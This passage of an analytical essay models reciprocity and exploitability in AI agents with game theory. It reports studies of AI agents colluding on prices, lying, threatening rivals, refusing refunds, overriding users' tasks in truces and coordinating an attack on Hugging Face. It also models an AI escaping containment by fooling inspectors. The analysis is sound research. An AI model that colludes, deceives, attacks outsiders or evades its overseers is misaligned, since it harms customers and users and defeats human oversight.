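Models from the same developer can also act ruthlessly. Futurism describes a simulated market, built by the AI safety company Andon Labs, in which agents run competing vending machines. Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of water to $3, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they were desperate. The setting and instructions may matter more than any general disposition. An agent running an office shop deals with friendly customers who ask for favours, while agents in the simulation fight a price war with rivals.

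*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies bargaining when one side knows less than the other. In one example, two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents negotiate over a bag of rice. The seller could get $1.29 for it elsewhere, which the buyer doesn't know, and offers it at a "fair price" of $1.95, a 51% markup. Training models to get better deals made them stronger bargainers but less honest. When both sides were trained together, the seller came out ahead rather than the two settling on a fair middle price, and their combined gains were smaller than those of untrained agents.

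Knowing what a partner wants doesn't seem to help models much either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents worked these out accurately and early, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often conceded what the other side valued without asking for something they valued in return. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. When the agents had to state what they wanted for each concession, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient.

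### What developers ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to treat other agents much as it would treat colleagues. Claude should be courteous and extend reasonable good faith, but also stay suitably guarded and adjust to how the other agents behave. It doesn't have to follow instructions from agents it isn't working for, and it may treat agents that prove hostile with suspicion. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

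This amounts to a reciprocity check based on conduct, in which the agent starts in good faith but can withdraw it if the other party behaves badly. Anthropic lets the model judge how many lapses to forgive and how much to risk on a stranger, and these judgments determine how exploitable the agent is. The guidance on negotiation would have covered the office shop, since customers who ask for a discount are the other party in a sale.

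The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec deal mainly with who may give a model orders. By default, OpenAI's models should treat instructions in quoted text or tool output as information, not commands. If a model follows this rule, a hostile agent can't take control of it by slipping orders into a document. The danger in the office shop was different, because customers could get what they wanted by asking, without giving orders.

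### Testing exploitability separately

The Cooperative AI Foundation objects that toy games reveal little about how advanced agents will behave. It proposes testing properties such as exploitability separately.

Several of these results support the objection. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears so often in training data. Rankings also change from game to game. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.00 points in a game called Weakest Link, while groups of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. But Claude did worst of the three models tested in a game about volunteering. Affonso found that models that cooperated a lot in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when they bargained, a difference that a single score for cooperativeness would hide.

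Simple games have an advantage over a realistic trial because experimenters can control the partner completely and calculate the best response to it. Huynh and colleagues could identify wasted contributions only because they knew when the outcome was certain. The same method could measure exploitability directly, by comparing what an agent earns with what it would have earned by refusing to cooperate. The two *SODE* measures don't do this, since a model can score well on both and still earn less from an extortioner than a model that gives in does.

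A proper test would also need partners that look for an agent's weaknesses, as the employees did when they talked the agent running the shop into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Most partners in these games follow a script or are other models playing for themselves, and neither kind tries to find out what a particular agent will tolerate.

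## Who is left out when concern must be returned

A reciprocity check excludes partners that refuse to help, but it can also exclude partners that have nothing to offer. Suppose an agent plays the donation game with a person who would gladly return a favour but has no money, skills or computing time that the agent could use. She gets 3 each time the agent helps. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, it helps her once, gets no help in return and stops, just as it would with a partner that refused.

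Other checks treat her differently. FairBot never helps her, because it can't prove that she will help. Levine's formula depends on how altruistic she is, so an agent that knew her character could keep helping. The Bayesian Reciprocator learns nothing from a partner that never had a choice, so it stays at its starting probability of 50%. That is above the threshold of one third, so it helps her too. It would help a newborn baby for the same reason. An agent using Levine's formula would treat the baby like a selfish partner, because a baby has no concern for others.

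Stronger parties can protect weaker ones. In Glass's game, Chivalry players protect unconditional cooperators by taking from anyone who would take from the cooperators. This works only while enough strong parties make their help depend on how the weak are doing.

### Sharing from concern and sharing from exchange

An agent might share with someone because it values her welfare, or because it gains more by dealing with her than by fighting or ignoring her. The terms on which it shares depend on which reason it has.

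Suppose an AI and humanity could fight over resources worth 1 in total. Each side cares only about its own share, and there is some chance that the fight destroys everything. If both sides would keep a deal, the Nash bargaining solution gives each side its expected share from fighting plus half of the expected loss from the fight.

| AI wins | People win | Everything is destroyed | People's share under a deal |
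|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 45% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Better security raises people's share, because it lowers the AI's chance of winning. As the AI becomes more powerful, the share shrinks toward nothing.

Now suppose the AI can simply decide how much to give, but has a concern weight of $w$ toward people. If people's welfare rises with the logarithm of what they have, so that each doubling is worth the same to them, the AI chooses their share $x$ to maximise

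$$(1 - x) + w\ln x, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = w.$$

If an AI gives people's welfare a weight of 0.01, people get 1% of the resources, however powerful the AI is. That is far less than they could get from a deal with a weak AI, but 20 times what they get in the last row of the table. The result depends on the first few resources being worth a great deal to people. If their welfare rose in direct proportion to their share, an AI that gave it any weight below 1 would keep everything.

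People seem to switch between the two reasons. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) reports experiments with a modified ultimatum game that varied the recipient's power over the result. Proposers offered less as recipients became weaker, but more once recipients had no power at all. The proposed explanation is that complete powerlessness made proposers feel socially responsible. Recipients didn't anticipate this and preferred to have more power.

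An agent without concern would have no such feeling to fall back on. Even for agents that have some concern, the experiments suggest that a little bargaining power can be worse than none, because it can make the other side treat the matter as a negotiation.

### Whether a powerful AI would spare people

An AI that shares only to get something in return has no reason to share with people who can't affect what it gets. It cooperates with others when their choices depend on its own, but gains nothing by cooperating with someone whose choice is fixed or no longer matters.

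People would still have something to offer if they controlled whether the AI could leave a secure computer. Suppose it promises them a share $s$ of everything it later controls. After its release it gets $1-s$ if it keeps the promise and 1 if it doesn't. If inspectors have a probability $d$ of catching a program that plans to cheat, and never release one they catch, then planning to cheat is worth $1-d$ on average. Honesty is the better plan when

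$$1 - s > 1 - d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > s.$$

A promise of 1% therefore looks easy to enforce, since inspectors need to catch only slightly more than one cheat in a hundred.

However, after its release the AI may be able to find out what the inspectors looked at and whether they would have noticed a plan to cheat. It could then keep its promise only if they would have noticed. People whose inspection was too weak to catch this plan would release the AI and get nothing in return.

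Anyone who understood a program well enough to rule out its breaking a bargain with people might also be able to build one that cared about people, which would make the bargain unnecessary. That may be too pessimistic, because checking one promise could be easier than giving an AI the right values. But people would also have to specify what the AI should do with their share, which is difficult in much the same way as giving it the right values.

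The opposing argument is that an AI might care slightly about weak agents regardless of what they can offer, and that this could be enough. In the formula above, a weight of one in a million gives people a millionth of the AI's resources. If those resources were the sun's entire output, people would receive about two thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Several arguments support this. People collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on animals and other weak agents. An agent that gives others so little weight gives up almost nothing, so competition puts little pressure on it to stop. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for treating people kindly.

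Sceptics reply that human kindness may come from peculiarities of human evolution, and that people are only one example. Training that continues after a system has become very capable may remove kindness wherever it is a disadvantage. An AI could also care about weak agents without helping them much, for instance by granting careless wishes or by replacing people with beings that are easier to please.

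The case for a little concern makes it hard to be confident that a powerful AI would care nothing for people. But it doesn't give developers a way to check whether a particular system cares about them, and people who survived on a tiny share would still lose control of nearly everything else.

### Recognition can also support spite

Any agent that withholds help from certain partners must be able to recognise them, and it can use the same ability to harm them. *The coevolution of recognition and social behavior* (Smead and Forber, 2016) models how this ability evolves together with helping and harming.

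Two agents meet at random and have a chance either to help or to harm each other. Helping works as in the donation game. Harming reduces the payoff of the agent that does it by $k$ and the other's by $h$. Conditional helpers help agents they recognise as their own type, and conditional harmers harm agents they recognise as a different type. An agent recognises type correctly with probability $r$, and otherwise mistakes its own type for another or another type for its own.

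Suppose everyone is a conditional helper with $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $r = 0.9$. Each agent helps in 90% of encounters and earns 1.8 on average. A new conditional helper with $r = 0.8$ receives help 90% of the time but gives it only 80% of the time, so it earns 1.9. Poorer recognition spreads because agents that mistakenly withhold help more often earn more. Once $r$ falls below 0.6, a purely selfish agent earns more than the helpers because they often mistake it for a helper, and helping collapses.

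Recognition has the opposite effect on conditional harmers. With $k = 1$, $h = 3$ and $r = 0.9$, they harm each other by mistake in a tenth of cases and lose 0.4 on average. A newcomer that never makes this mistake loses 0.3, so better recognition spreads. When recognition is perfect, harmers do better than selfish agents once harmers make up more than a quarter of the population, because they harm selfish agents but not each other.

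Smead and Forber also include a type that helps its own kind and harms everyone else. If $p$ is the share of encounters that offer a chance to help, a newcomer with slightly poorer recognition saves $pc$ and loses $(1-p)k$ for each unit by which its recognition is worse. Recognition therefore lasts only when

$$p \le \frac{k}{k + c}.$$

In simulations, agents that helped conditionally but never harmed always died out. Agents that combined help with harm spread from many starting points, but when helping and harming reduced an agent's own payoff equally, they spread only if chances to harm were more common than chances to help. Three rules for deciding who counts as the same type gave similar results.

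The result applies best to agents that judge a partner by a label, such as a certificate showing who developed it. In the model, a newcomer keeps receiving full help, however rarely it helps others, because it belongs to the right type. If the others also considered its conduct, it would lose their help by making convenient mistakes. A developer can also keep its agents' recognition accurate by testing it, without giving them anyone to harm.

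Research on animals supports the connection between recognition and spite. According to *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, spite can evolve only if individuals harm others but spare those genetically closer to them. Harming everyone alike can also evolve, but it is selfish rather than spiteful, because it evolves only by reducing competition for the individual that does it or for its offspring.

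Letting agents choose their partners doesn't rule out spite either. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* describes a model in which agents learn whom to interact with and imitate each other's behaviour. Behaviour that harms both the agent and others can spread in this model even if agents generally have no strong tendency to interact with those unlike themselves.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

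Agents can also harm outsiders without any spite. Two agents that give each other full weight and everyone else none will accept a deal that gives them 1 unit and leaves a stranger 100 units worse off. The parochial efficient type, which did so well under partner choice, would accept it too.

Sellers that care only about themselves can reach a similar result through reciprocity if each keeps its price high as long as the others do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market in which three to eight AI sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

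AI sellers may set matching prices without reciprocating, because copies of one model often make the same choice independently. Either way, their customers pay more and aren't part of the arrangement.

Cooperation between agents can also harm the people they work for. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents often sabotaged each other, but 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several runs, the Mythos agents held a tournament to see which version ran best, and the losers gave up what their own users had asked for.

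A truce is better than sabotage, and the users' instructions couldn't all be carried out. But the agents made a decision that their users should have made. In many of the other truces, the agents asked a human to step in, which avoids sabotage without abandoning anyone's instructions.

Training an agent to resist exploitation can put outsiders at risk. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude formed cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulated vending-machine market mentioned earlier. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8. A customer waiting for a refund is easy to mistreat because she has already paid and has little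 left to withhold.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. This shows that agents can coordinate against an outsider, but not that reciprocity was the cause. Anderson reports that some agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it. OpenAI thinks an important factor was that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to other agents. Imitation and deference could produce the same coordination without any agent returning a favour.

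### A floor that nobody can forfeit

A designer doesn't have to choose between unconditional concern and concern that can fall to zero. The agent can give everyone a small fixed weight, called a floor here, and make only the rest depend on the partner:

$$w_{ij} = w_0 + v\,p_{ij}$$

Here $w_0$ is the floor, $p_{ij}$ is the agent's confidence that the partner returns help, and $v$ is the most that this confidence can add. Trust, concessions and help that requires sacrifice depend on the partner's conduct or commitments, but nothing a partner does can remove the floor.

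Suppose the floor is 0.1 and $v$ is 0.4. The agent then reaches the donation game's usual threshold of one third only if it is at least 58% confident that its partner reciprocates. Once it knows that a partner always defects, its weight falls to 0.1 and it refuses to donate. The table shows how much the agent loses against a known defector at different floors.

| Floor | Does the agent help a known defector? | Agent's loss per round |
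|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.1 | No | 0 |
| 0.3 | No | 0 |
| 0.34 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 |

A floor below $c/b$ doesn't reduce the agent's payoff in this game because it never leads the agent to help. An agent with a floor above $c/b$ is as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator. A low floor matters only in other situations, where the agent can prevent a large loss by giving up little or could gain by causing one. The next table shows how an agent with a floor of 0.1 treats the same defector in such situations.

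| Possible action | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent's utility | Does the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help in the donation game | −1 | +3 | −0.7 | No |
| Warn the partner that its server is failing | −0.01 | +4 | +0.39 | Yes |
| Destroy data worth 20 to the partner | +1 | −20 | −1 | No |
| Destroy data worth 5 to the partner | +1 | −5 | +0.5 | Yes |

The last row shows that a low floor protects poorly against harm, since the agent will destroy up to 10 units of someone else's property to gain 1 for itself. Raising the floor would fix this, but it would also make the agent accept greater sacrifices to help others. It seems better to add a separate rule against lying, stealing and destroying property, whatever the other party has done.

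Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* combines similar elements without giving numbers. Claude should keep caring about the wellbeing of people in a conversation even when it isn't working for them, and the passage attaches no condition to this. But its courtesy toward other AI agents depends on their being courteous too. Claude also doesn't represent the other side in a negotiation, so caring about that side doesn't oblige it to make concessions.

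A floor of help for everyone also needn't weaken a partner's reason to cooperate. If an agent playing tit-for-tat gives cooperators and defectors alike warnings worth 0.5 per round, the difference in payoff between cooperating and defecting stays the same. Forgiveness does weaken that reason, because it gives defectors some of the help otherwise reserved for cooperators.

If an agent guarantees everyone only a low minimum of concern, a person with nothing to give still gets no help that requires a sacrifice from the agent. To include her, the agent could lower its confidence in a partner only when that partner is able to help but refuses. Her inability to help would then not count against her.

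### What remains exploitable

A floor limits how much an agent can lose relative to what the other party gains. With a floor of 0.1, the agent never gives up more than a tenth of what it believes the recipient will gain. A partner can still exploit the floor by creating a large enough need. In the earlier backup example, the agent wouldn't spend 2 units to rebuild data worth 4. It would if the data were worth 30, so a selfish partner could skip the backup and leave the agent to rebuild the data. Someone who threatens a third party can likewise get the agent to give up as much as a tenth of the harm they threaten.

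Small favours also add up. A partner that asks for a thousand warnings at 0.01 units each takes 10 units from the agent. The designer can set a budget for such help, but partners that use up the budget leave less for those who need it.

The number of claimants is harder to control, since a developer can run a thousand copies of an agent and have each claim the floor separately. Reserving the floor for people would make this tactic more difficult, but it would encourage agents to pass themselves off as human. It would also leave out any AI systems whose welfare matters.

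When an agent bargains with a selfish partner, even a floor of 0.1 on the weight it gives the partner's payoff reduces its own share under the Nash solution from 0.50 to 0.44. The designer can avoid this by having the agent bargain as if that weight were zero and apply the floor everywhere else.

Making an exception for those who can't reciprocate gives others a reason to pretend they can't. In the donation game, the agent has to catch more than one pretender in three to make honesty the better choice, the same share as when selfish agents pretend to be reciprocators. Checks that strict may also reject some people who really have nothing to give, especially if they can't prove it.
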